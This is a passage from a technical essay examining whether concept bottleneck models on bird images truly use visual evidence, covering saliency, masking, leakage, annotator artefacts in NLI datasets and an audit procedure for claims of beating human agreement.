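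Someone inspecting the photograph could reasonably answer "no black wing visible", which is recorded as a zero. The part of the model that names the species treats that zero as evidence that the bird belongs to a species without black wings. This failure would not occur if the score represented what is visible in the photograph. Shin and colleagues recommend leaving such concepts alone.

Other experiments avoid the failure by giving the model answers that a user might not have. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that prompts a person for the concepts most likely to improve its identification of a bird. In the example photographs, it requests the colour under a tail that is in shadow and the shape of folded wings. The paper presents this as a strength, since the model cannot work out these features itself, but the person usually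 can't see them either. The simulated user in the experiments could always reply because the answers came from the species labels. Each reply ruled out species that lacked the feature, and accuracy improved quickly. A real user with only the photograph would often have to say that they did not know, or recognise the bird and answer from memory.

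## Does the model use the evidence for the concept?

A concept prediction is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would inspect to judge the concept, such as the wing for "black wing". Agreement with the labels can't show whether a model used the wing or only recognised the species. Researchers can find out through experiments on the photographs, in which they trace a prediction back to the pixels that produced it, hide part of the bird, or change only one feature.

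### Saliency maps and body parts

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel of an image affects one of a model's outputs. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made such maps for concept bottleneck models of the birds. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the methods they tried for "leg color" highlighted the leg. The models had predicted the concepts correctly for these photographs, but apparently from the wrong evidence. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, found that different concepts often had similar maps, and concluded that a model could predict the length of a bird's bill without seeing the bill.

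These examples are not measurements, and the maps may be misleading. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept-based models.

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) scored how often a model's concept predictions were based on the right part of the image. The bird dataset records where 15 body parts are in each photograph. For each concept about a body part, they made a map with Grad-CAM++, which estimates which regions of an image raised an output. They then drew a box 90 pixels wide around the map's highest point and checked whether it contained the right part. Standard concept bottleneck models built on eight image networks passed this check only 11.7% to 26.2% of the time. If the images were 224 pixels wide, a common size, the box covered about 16% of the picture, so some of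 these results are no better than placing the box at random. In one photograph, the map for "gray forehead" peaked on the bird's underside, and removing the head lowered the predicted probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

A low score could mean that the model used the wrong region or that Grad-CAM++ identified the wrong region. Huang and colleagues' redesigned model scored between 42.4% and 70.5% with similar species accuracy, but they located its predictions from its internal maps instead of with Grad-CAM++, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method. They avoided this problem in a second test by blacking out the relevant part of the bird. The redesigned model's concept accuracy fell considerably, as it should if the model uses that part.

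### How much of the photograph a model needs

Saralajew and colleagues avoided saliency methods by building models that compute each concept score from a small square patch of the photograph. A patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2% of their images. The model scores every patch and keeps the highest score for each concept. It can find a black area anywhere on the bird, but it can't combine evidence from the beak with evidence from the tail.

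They trained these models on species labels and compared them with a standard network whose scores can depend on most or all of the photograph. They then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the concept scores alone. The probe's accuracy measures how much information the scores contain about the species.

| Region behind each concept score | Concept accuracy | AUC | Species named correctly by the probe |
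|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patch | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| 17-pixel patch | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | 76.2% | 74.0% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information in an ordinary model's scores therefore seems to come from visual context that doesn't fit in a patch. With 33-pixel patches, the probe does about as well as the best classifier given the workers' labels (37.5%).

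The fall in concept accuracy is harder to interpret. A person who could see only nine pixels at a time would also struggle to recognise a bill's shape or a striped breast, so a model may need a wider view for good reasons. The 76.2% in the last row is below the roughly 80% that always answering "absent" would achieve, although the AUC shows that the scores still contain some information. The standard network also differs from the patch models in more than region size, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap between the first two rows isn't purely an effect of hiding context.

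A small patch can also be in the wrong place. The model keeps the highest value from anywhere in the photograph, so its score for "black wing" could come from the bird's face.

### Which patch produces the score

With a patch model, researchers can find the exact patch that produced each score. Saralajew and colleagues did this for the 33-pixel model, which they trained once on species labels and once on the workers' labels for individual photographs. They counted a prediction as correctly placed if the centre of its patch was within about 34 pixels of the relevant body part.

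| Body part named in the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on workers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image. The model trained on species labels therefore finds the tail less often than a randomly chosen point might. Saralajew and colleagues found that it mostly uses the head, even for concepts about the body, wings and tail. A patch that identifies the species predicts all of that species' concept labels, and the head is often the most distinctive part.

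This also makes the 80% for head concepts less reassuring. A model that used the head for every concept would locate head concepts correctly even if it could not tell a black forehead from a black crown or judge whether either was present.

A stricter test uses pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. It measures how often the patch is closer to the part named in the concept than to the other part. Guessing would score 50%. The model trained on workers' labels scored 56.9%, slightly better than the 51.9% scored by the model trained on species labels.

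The two versions have the same architecture and use the same photographs, so the difference between them is good evidence that species labels encourage the model to use the head. At least part of the problem on the birds therefore comes from the labels. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) warned in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that, without tests on datasets such as those with instance-level labels, people might assume that concept bottleneck models can't use meaningful evidence at all.

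Anyone choosing between the two versions by reported concept accuracy would have picked the wrong one. The version trained on species labels mostly used the head, but it matched 90% of its labels, while the better-placed version matched 75% of a different set of labels.

The placement test includes only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and parts that were visible, so it can't show what causes false positives. Saralajew and colleagues also ran it only on the patch model, because standard models don't provide comparable maps.

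### Hiding the relevant part

Researchers can test any model by hiding part of the bird. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) say that a model respects locality if changes outside a concept's region don't affect its prediction of that concept. They measure this with changes chosen to disrupt the prediction, realistic changes, and masks that cover part of the image.

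A model that ignored the photograph would pass any such test, so it is also necessary to hide the relevant region and see whether the prediction changes. Saralajew and colleagues report that whichever region Raman and colleagues masked in the bird photographs, the concept accuracy of concept embedding models and a related probabilistic design changed by at most 3.5 points. Saralajew and colleagues take this to mean that the predictions hardly depend on the relevant region. The stable accuracy is less surprising if the labels describe the species, because "black wing" is then still correct when a mask covers the wing.

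Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, found a similar problem in label-free models, where large pretrained models, rather than human annotators, determine the concepts in each image. Label-free models often rely on regions visually unrelated to the concept. Saralajew and colleagues report that the models' concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after Jeon and colleagues deleted the concept's region. Majority voting among crowdworkers can't have caused this.

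Saralajew and colleagues ran their own version of the test by blurring the part of the bird that the concept names, an unrelated part, or a random area. The table shows how far the concept score fell on average in each case. The figures for unrelated parts and random areas follow from the differences the paper reports.

| What they blurred | 33-pixel patch model (scores from −1 to 1) | Concept embedding model (scores from 0 to 1) |
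|---|---|---|
| The named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

For the concept embedding model, blurring the part a concept describes lowers the score by only 0.017 more than blurring a random area, and by only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. If the model relied on the wing to predict "black wing", blurring the wing should lower the score far more than blurring an unrelated part such as the throat.

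The patch model responds much more strongly, but mainly for head concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part each concept refers to, the model's scores fell by 0.755 for head concepts but by only 0.135 for other concepts.

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the models use different score scales, image networks, cropping and sets of photographs. The scale matters especially for the concept embedding model, because its scores are probabilities, and a probability close to 1 can fall only slightly even when much of the evidence is lost. For example, a fall from 0.993 to 0.953 is only 0.04, but it reduces the odds from about 150:1 to 20:1. Blurring may also leave much of a part's colour intact, and many of the concepts are colours. Neither problem explains why blurring the right part has almost the same effect as blurring an unrelated part.

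Blurring the named part also changed the concept embedding model's choice of species in 19.4% of cases, even though its concept scores stayed almost the same.

### Birds with one feature replaced

Hiding a wing shows what happens when the evidence is missing, but showing the model a bird whose features contradict its species is more informative. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, created 38,400 synthetic images of such birds, including a blue jay with a yellow crown. The images cover 33 species from CUB and 32 replacement features in 768 combinations.

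Image generators asked to give a blue jay a new feature tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images together, one of the blue jay and one of a bird with the desired feature. At each step, they averaged the most similar parts of the two computations, reducing this averaging as the images took shape. They then used another model to select the images that showed the new feature most clearly, and had people check a sample. For the 17 features that standard concept models also predict, the intended labels were 98.9% accurate according to people's ratings.

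The table gives their main results. The second column shows how often a model wrongly includes the old feature, which is one minus the rate they report for correctly leaving it out.

| | Reports the new feature | Still reports the old feature | Matches CUB labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, species labels, parts trained independently | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Concept bottleneck, species labels, parts trained together | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
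| Concept bottleneck, workers' labels, parts trained independently | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, workers' labels, parts trained together | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

On the ordinary photographs, the first two models match the species labels about 14 points more often than people do. On the altered birds, people find the new feature more than twice as often as any of the models. These results show that a model can score above human agreement without perceiving the concept better than people do.

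Bader and colleagues point out that every model scores below 50%, which they treat as chance, on the new feature. That baseline is too high, since a model that answered "present" at random for a fifth of the concepts would find only 20% of the new features. The first two columns give a better comparison. Both models trained on species labels report the removed feature more often than the one that replaced it. Models trained on workers' labels do slightly better by this measure, even though they find the new feature less often.

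The concept embedding model does best, and its answers clearly depend on the altered feature to some extent. This is difficult to reconcile with Saralajew and colleagues' experiment, where blurring had almost no effect on it. The two groups may have ended up with quite different models, since Bader and colleagues' version matches only 81.3% of the CUB labels and Saralajew and colleagues' matches 95%. If so, Bader and colleagues' version may be better grounded in the evidence, despite its much lower score.

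Some of the failures could arise because the images are synthetic. Bader and colleagues limited this risk by choosing species that a separate bird classifier recognised in every generated test image, but the generated plumage might still differ from the plumage in a concept model's training images. The people also had an easier task because they picked one option from a group, such as the possible crown colours, while the models predicted each feature separately.

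Bader and colleagues gave a similar multiple-choice task to general-purpose models that learned to match images with text. The best of them chose the new feature 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The models chose the old feature in 18–27% of cases. They hadn't been trained on CUB's species labels, so the tendency to report what is typical of a bird isn't unique to that dataset.

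### When indirect evidence is legitimate

An ungrounded prediction can still be correct. If a photograph shows only a crow's head, a birdwatcher can still correctly say that its wings are black. Saralajew and colleagues count workers' labels for features that are out of sight as noise, but a worker who recognised the bird could have reasonably inferred them.

Whether such a prediction is a mistake depends on what the concept means. If "black wing" means that the bird has black wings, the species is excellent evidence, and the score shouldn't fall when something hides the wing. If it means that a black wing is visible in the photograph, the species is not enough. Koh and colleagues' labels fit the first meaning better. Under that meaning, the blurring test is too strict, because it penalises a model for predicting wing colour from the species.

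The altered birds are a problem on either reading. Their new features are in plain view, so "blue crown" is wrong for a blue jay whose crown has been changed to yellow. People also infer hidden features from the species, but they correct the inference when they can see the feature. A model that still reports a blue crown is using the species instead of the visible evidence.

Using these inferences as explanations is also a problem. Suppose a model recognizes a crow, infers from this that the bird has black wings, and then gives black wings as a reason for calling it a crow. The bird may be a crow and may have black wings, but the inference about its wings gives the user no independent reason to believe it is a crow.

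### Leakage and its defence

Even a perfectly grounded score can contain information about more than its concept. A score for "black wing" might be slightly higher for glossy wings than for dull ones, and the part of the model that names the species could learn to use the difference. Researchers call this information leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) propose separate measures for leaked information about the final output and about other concepts, and they find both kinds in concept embedding models.

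The first kind has a simple definition in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the label for concept *i*, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of that concept and Y the species. The representation leaks information about the species if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Leakage and poor grounding are therefore different faults. A model that always recognised the species and copied its labels from a table would have no leakage, because its scores would be identical to the labels, but it would be poorly grounded because it would never use the wings. The model that detects glossy wings leaks, although it uses the right part of the bird.

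In an experiment with knee x-rays, Margeloiu and colleagues trained the two parts of a model together but allowed it only one concept. Its typical error in predicting the arthritis grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor given the correct value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. A jointly trained model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single score named after one symptom contained nearly as much information about the grade as all ten scores did.

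Saralajew and colleagues' concept embedding model identified bird species correctly 76.9% of the time, but a probe given only the model's visible concept scores was correct 69.7% of the time. With workers' labels, the gap grew to about 15 points. A user who sees only the scores therefore misses some of the information behind the decision.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that most work on these models is wrong to treat leakage as something to eliminate, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. For example, if the list omits scales, a model may be unable to recognise reptiles accurately without information beyond the listed concepts.

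Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has two components: C̄ᵢ, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder, Rᵢ. Let X be the image, and let C and R stand for all the concept labels and all the remainders. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the remainders contain whatever the image reveals about the species beyond the concepts:

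I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second condition, localization, is that the information that a concept adds about the species is in the component that the user can change:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here, the subscript −*i* means all the other concepts. "Localization" refers to a place in the model's internal representation, not in the photograph.

To encourage this kind of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga penalizes the model during training for misidentifying the species after it receives the correct value of every concept. The main demonstration uses only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model without leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional, unrestricted values and the penalty was correct 73.3% of the time. It predicted the concepts about equally well (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%) and still improved when it received corrections.

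Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used to identify each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, compared with 2.0 when the leaky model was trained without the penalty. This suggests that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the other model. But the 500 unnamed values still matter, since most of the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from them.

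The argument refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it doesn't show that the concept predictions are grounded. The experiments use Koh and colleagues' species-level labels, so both the AUC and the corrections refer to what is typical of a species. A model that inferred every concept from the bird's head could do equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that spurious cues are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general weakness of deep learning. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but they want to know where the extra information comes from before crediting the concepts with it.

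### What a score based on a proxy is good for

A score based on a proxy cue is still useful when only the answer matters. A model that recognises crows can find photographs of black-winged birds in a large collection, if the collection resembles the training data. It can also estimate how common black wings are in the collection, and it may be better than a grounded model at inferring features that a photograph doesn't show.

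A model that infers plumage from the species is much less useful for finding exceptions. It will tend to miss an albino crow, and it may fail on a species it has never seen. Its scores are also unreliable as explanations of individual decisions, because a user who reads "black wing: 97%" will assume that the wing contributed to the score, even if it did not.

The problem is most awkward when a user corrects a score. Suppose a model's score for "curved beak" actually follows the colour of the bird's head, and the part of the model that names the species learned from those scores. That part then treats a high score as evidence of a particular head colour. If a user sees a straight beak and sets the score to zero, the model treats the change as evidence of a different head colour, and may reject the right species even though the correction is accurate. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument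 but don't test it on real corrections.

Training the second part on the labels instead of the model's scores would prevent this problem, because that part would never be trained on the proxy. But if the labels describe species rather than individual birds, the second part would still be trained only on typical birds, and an accurate correction could still lead to a wrong prediction, as with Shin and colleagues' white-bellied black terns.

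## Does the model copy the habits of the annotators?

A model that ignores the wing may have learned how the annotators tend to answer, rather than using the species. An annotation artefact is a regularity in the labels that comes from how researchers collected them, not from the concept. A model that learns such regularities can match the labels more often than a second annotator would, because the second annotator has only the photograph.

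### Learning individual annotators

Suppose half of all annotators call a beak curved if it bends at all, while the other half require a pronounced hook. Each annotator is consistent, but the two groups disagree on 30% of the photographs. Two annotators chosen at random then agree 85% of the time. A model given only the photograph can't agree with a random annotator more than 85% of the time either, because any answer it gives for a slightly bent beak matches only half the annotators.

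Now suppose the same people labelled the training and test photographs, and each labelled birds from one region. If the model can work out the annotator's standard from the landscape 80% of the time, it scores 94% (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80). The nine-point lead does not come from judging beaks better, and it would disappear if new people labelled the test photographs.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models copy annotators' habits in three English datasets. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They first trained BERT, a language model from 2018, with and without a code identifying the crowdworker who produced each example.

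| Dataset | Examples | Crowdworkers | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant. BERT could also often recognise the most productive workers from the text alone. Its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five workers in CommonsenseQA and 0.80 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. In MultiNLI, its F1 stayed below 0.5.

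Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on workers whose examples it had never seen. For five groups of OpenBookQA workers, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell for only about half of the groups. To check whether the new workers had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of each of the most productive workers' examples into the training data, one worker at a time. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in both question datasets, which wouldn't have happened if the questions were just harder. In MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

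These workers wrote the examples as well as the answers, so BERT could recognise their favourite words and topics. Labelling a photograph doesn't change it, so a model trained on concept labels can identify the annotator only if the researchers distributed the images in some systematic way, as in the example with regions. If one person supplied most of the labels, the model can copy that person's habits without identifying anyone, which is closer to what Koops and colleagues suspected of the chord-recognition systems.

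Later work suggests that models learn less about individual annotators than we might expect from this. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets to predict how particular annotators would rate particular texts. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. If the algorithms had relied heavily on personal habits, they should have done best on the annotators who had supplied the most ratings, but the researchers found no significant benefit. The algorithms did better on annotators who tended to agree with everyone else, which is what we would expect if the algorithms had mainly learned a shared standard. Personal habits may still have contributed, and some of the algorithms were simple averages that could hardly have learned them.

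In the bird data, annotators' individual habits can't explain the model's 95% match with species labels, because the vote within each species cancels them out. Those habits could matter for a model trained and scored on single workers' labels, but such models score only about 80%, which is no better than annotators agree with each other.

CelebA's labels for high cheekbones are a better candidate for a copied habit, because the labelling company applied its own standard fairly consistently. Its staff would share the habit, perhaps because of an unpublished instruction.

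### Cues from the collection procedure

Some of the annotators' habits come from the task researchers set them. To build MultiNLI and an earlier dataset, SNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three more: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The model's task is to identify which of the three kinds of sentence the worker was writing.

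Nobody should be able to do natural language inference without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only the sentences the workers had written. The classifier, which only counted words and pairs of words, was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% of the time on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

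The workers had taken similar shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote about cats, since many of the original pictures showed dogs. When the sentence had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". When it only might be true, they added a reason or purpose, which made the sentence longer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave an example premise about two dogs running through a field, with sample answers that mentioned animals outdoors and puppies running "to catch a stick".

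Such cues can raise a model's score above human agreement. One premise in SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. To contradict it, a worker wrote that she was not taking money for any of them. A second person could reasonably disagree that this is a contradiction, because she might not have sold one yet. A model that has learned what "not" usually means in this dataset will still match the label, because the label records what the worker was trying to write. Xu and colleagues' most confident finding that a model beat the average annotator was on this same task, and their test can't show whether cues like these contributed.

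Gururangan and colleagues also split the test sets according to whether the simple classifier was right. The best of three full models, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI's first test set it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts. But the hard part contains the examples whose cues point to the wrong answer, so it isn't a neutral sample. The 72.7% on SNLI's hard part is about twice what guessing would give, so the model must also have been comparing the two sentences.

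Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a finding by Poliak and colleagues that, on six of ten inference datasets, models that weren't shown the premise beat always guessing the most common answer. Researchers then tried to collect harder data. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples over three rounds that were intended to fool existing models. When trained on this data alone, RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, scored about 43% on each of the last two rounds. Without the premise it scored 42.6% and 41.5%, so seeing the premise barely helped. The new examples lacked most of the easy cues, and the models of 2019 could do little without them.

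The way researchers collect concept labels can leave cues, even though photographs don't contain the annotator's words. For example, the zeros in the knee x-ray data stand for features that nobody assessed in people with healthy joints.

Datasets of concepts in text are more exposed to this problem. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short texts in which a concept such as ambition or envy was either present or absent. They used these texts to train probes that detect a concept from another language model's internal activity. SNLI was built in the same way, except that people wrote the texts. To limit cues that could give away the label, the researchers had both texts in a pair imitate the structure of the same passage from an old book, and they removed texts that contained words such as "ambitious".

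Even so, a probe that received only an average of context-free word representations, which is little more than a list of the words used, detected ambition with 87% accuracy. The better probes in the same model reached about 92%. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the words can be real evidence of ambition, as when someone aims to reach a million followers. A sentence on its own, by contrast, is never evidence about whether another sentence implies it. But some of the 87% could come from the habits of the model that wrote the texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues only checked samples of the texts by eye, and they acknowledge that subtle patterns may remain.

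### Leaving out disputed items

A model's score can also rise above human agreement because researchers removed the items on which people disagreed. Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 20,148 social media posts in the HateXplain dataset as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained BERT on the majority labels. The model matched the majority label on 69.1% of all test posts, with a rate of 80.1% when the workers were unanimous and 57.9% when they disagreed.

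About half of the test posts were disputed. If each of these split two to one, two workers agreed, on average, on about 67% of all the test posts. Someone who dropped the disputed posts but still used 67% as the figure for human agreement could report that the model beat people by 80% to 67%. But the workers agreed on every remaining post, because only posts they agreed on were kept.

It would be a similar mistake to conclude from the concept dataset of Abdelwahab and colleagues that a classifier did far better than the human annotators. Four people labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.75 for both concepts. The classifier matched the human labels on 98% of the texts for ambition and 93% for envy.

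But between measuring agreement and measuring accuracy, Abdelwahab and colleagues removed the contested texts. They kept a text only if all four annotators agreed and at most one marked it as borderline, or if three agreed and no borderline mark cast doubt on the majority. They measured accuracy on the remaining 360 texts for ambition and 471 for envy. The kappa presumably covers all the texts, since they report it before describing the filter, but they don't say so.

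We can make a fairer comparison with some assumptions. If "present" and "absent" were equally common, a kappa of 0.75 means that two annotators agreed on 87.5% of the texts. If the filter removed only texts on which the annotators disagreed, we can also estimate how well they agreed on the rest.

| | Ambition | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree, all texts | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Two annotators agree, remaining texts | 91–93% | 90–91% |
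| One annotator matches the majority, remaining texts | about 96% | about 95% |
| Classifier matches the majority, remaining texts | 98% | 93% |

The classifier's lead shrinks to about two points for ambition, and it falls about two points behind for envy. Neither difference means much, because both sides had an advantage. Each annotator's own label counted toward the majority they were compared with, and the classifier's developers refined its instructions until it scored above 90% on hand-labelled texts, apparently these same ones. The filter probably also added a few points to the classifier's score. If the classifier had matched half of the removed texts, its accuracy on the full sets would have been about 93.5% for ambition and 90.5% for envy.

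The 98% is also the score of the classifier, GPT-4o, rather than of the probes. GPT-4o read each text and answered a question about it. The probes learned from its labels and were scored against them, on pairs of texts to which GPT-4o had given opposite answers. Choosing these pairs filtered the texts a second time, and there is no human agreement figure for the texts that remained. Abdelwahab and colleagues don't claim to have beaten people, and removing doubtful texts is a sensible way to check a classifier, but it would be a mistake to compare the classifier's score with human agreement on a different set of texts.

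The bird comparison doesn't have this particular problem, because the workers' 82% and the models' 95% refer to the same 112 concepts.

### A similar mistake in brain research

The way researchers divide data into training and test sets can also inflate a score. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues used 43 language models to predict recordings of people's brain activity. In one dataset, the best model, GPT2-XL, explained 100% of the variation that wasn't due to noise. They took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, works by predicting the next word.

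In that dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time, with one brain scan per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned the sentences to training and test sets at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring scans are similar whatever the sentences mean.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a predictor that contained no information about language. It gave similar values to sentences close together in a passage and unrelated values to sentences from different passages. With the random division, it predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 62.7% in the other.

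They then kept each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, which makes their predictor useless by design. GPT2-XL could still predict some of the activity, but sentence length, sentence position and context-free word representations accounted for 81% and 90% of what it explained. An untrained GPT2-XL had also scored surprisingly well, but sentence length and position alone accounted for practically everything it explained.

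The same group reached a less severe conclusion in a larger, peer-reviewed study, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). When they divided the data properly, GPT2-XL still significantly outperformed the language-free predictor on all three datasets, including one on which Feghhi and colleagues had found only chance performance. Models that use context also consistently beat context-free word representations, as Schrimpf and colleagues had reported. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many other studies had avoided the flaw.

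Defenders of the comparison between models and brains have other evidence. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that the correlations survive several robustness checks and depend on training with human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predict brain activity in Mandarin, English and French, but concluded that this reveals less about shared mechanisms than researchers had assumed. The original scores were therefore inflated, but they reflected some real relationship between models and brain activity.

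A sentence's passage predicts the scan much as a bird photograph's species predicts its labels, and in both cases the test set contains new members of groups that the model has already seen. The language-free predictor works like a table of species labels, scoring well without any information about the individual sentence. A model that scores equally well may or may not be using that information.

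### Habits that annotators share

Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on data from annotators who did not contribute to the training data. This exposes habits that differ from person to person, but not habits that all annotators share.

In MultiNLI, training BERT on some of a worker's examples hardly changed its accuracy on the rest of them, so individual habits seem to matter little there. Yet Gururangan and colleagues' classifier could guess more than half of the answers without the premise. The workers had the same task and took the same shortcuts, so a new group would probably have used "nobody" and "never" in the same way. Testing a model without the premise therefore detects shared habits that testing it on new annotators' examples would miss.

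Annotators can also share biases in judgement, and a model that learns their consensus learns those biases without any leak. In HateXplain, workers who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive usually highlighted many of the same words as their reason, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that these workers read the post in the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful, though with three workers per post they can't rule out carelessness. The majority's answer became the label, and on disputed posts the model gave that answer 58% of the time and a minority worker's answer 29% of the time. New workers from the same population would probably divide in much the same way, so the model would score about as well against them.

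Whether copying the annotators is a fault depends on the concept. If an offensive post is one that most people find offensive, a model that follows the majority is right, at least for the population that supplied the labels, though another community might find different posts offensive. But if crowdworkers label a straight beak as curved because of the camera angle, a model that copies them is wrong. Recruiting more crowdworkers would not reveal the mistake, because they would make it too, so someone would have to see the bird from another angle.

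## Tests that separate the explanations

When a model's accuracy on a concept exceeds human agreement, a researcher can test the possible explanations in turn. The six steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. If the model's accuracy no longer exceeds human agreement after the first step, there is no gap left to explain, although the model may still be using a proxy cue.

The example throughout is an invented dataset with 2,000 test photographs of birds from 40 species, and the concept is "red crown". A quarter of the species usually have a red crown. In every species, 90% of the photographs show the usual crown, and the rest show exceptions such as young birds without red feathers. Six people from a pool of 60 label each photograph, and the same pool labelled the training data. They are right 85% of the time on average, and their errors are independent.

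The developers report that their model matches the majority of five annotators on 88.8% of the photographs, while two annotators agree with each other on 74.5%. They conclude that the model recognises red crowns better than people do.

### Step one: make the same comparison for both

The model and the annotators need the same metric, the same photographs and the same reference labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure for this. They designed it to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, but it works for any model:

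1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, measure how well the model matches the remaining annotators, and how well the absent annotator matches them.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the difference is statistically significant, then repeat for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.

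The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. With yes-or-no labels and an odd number of remaining annotators, the difference in the third step is the model's score against their majority minus the absent annotator's score. This is because both counts go up when the model and the absent annotator give the same answer, and exactly one of them agrees with the majority when they differ.

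Calderon and colleagues include a margin in the model's favour because human labels cost more. A model that passes with this margin may be a sensible substitute for people even if it is slightly worse. To claim that the model is better than people, a researcher should set the margin to zero.

In the invented data, an annotator matches the majority of the other five on 83.1% of photographs. Measured against this figure, the model's lead falls from 14.3 points to 5.7, so most of the original lead came from comparing the annotators' pairwise agreement with the model's score against a consensus. The remaining lead is real, but this step can't show whether it comes from averaging, from the species or from the annotators' habits.

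### Step two: estimate the ceiling from different annotators

The ceiling and the model's score should come from different people's labels, as in Inoshita's method. The auditors split the 60 annotators into two groups of 30, and each photograph gets labels from three people in each group.

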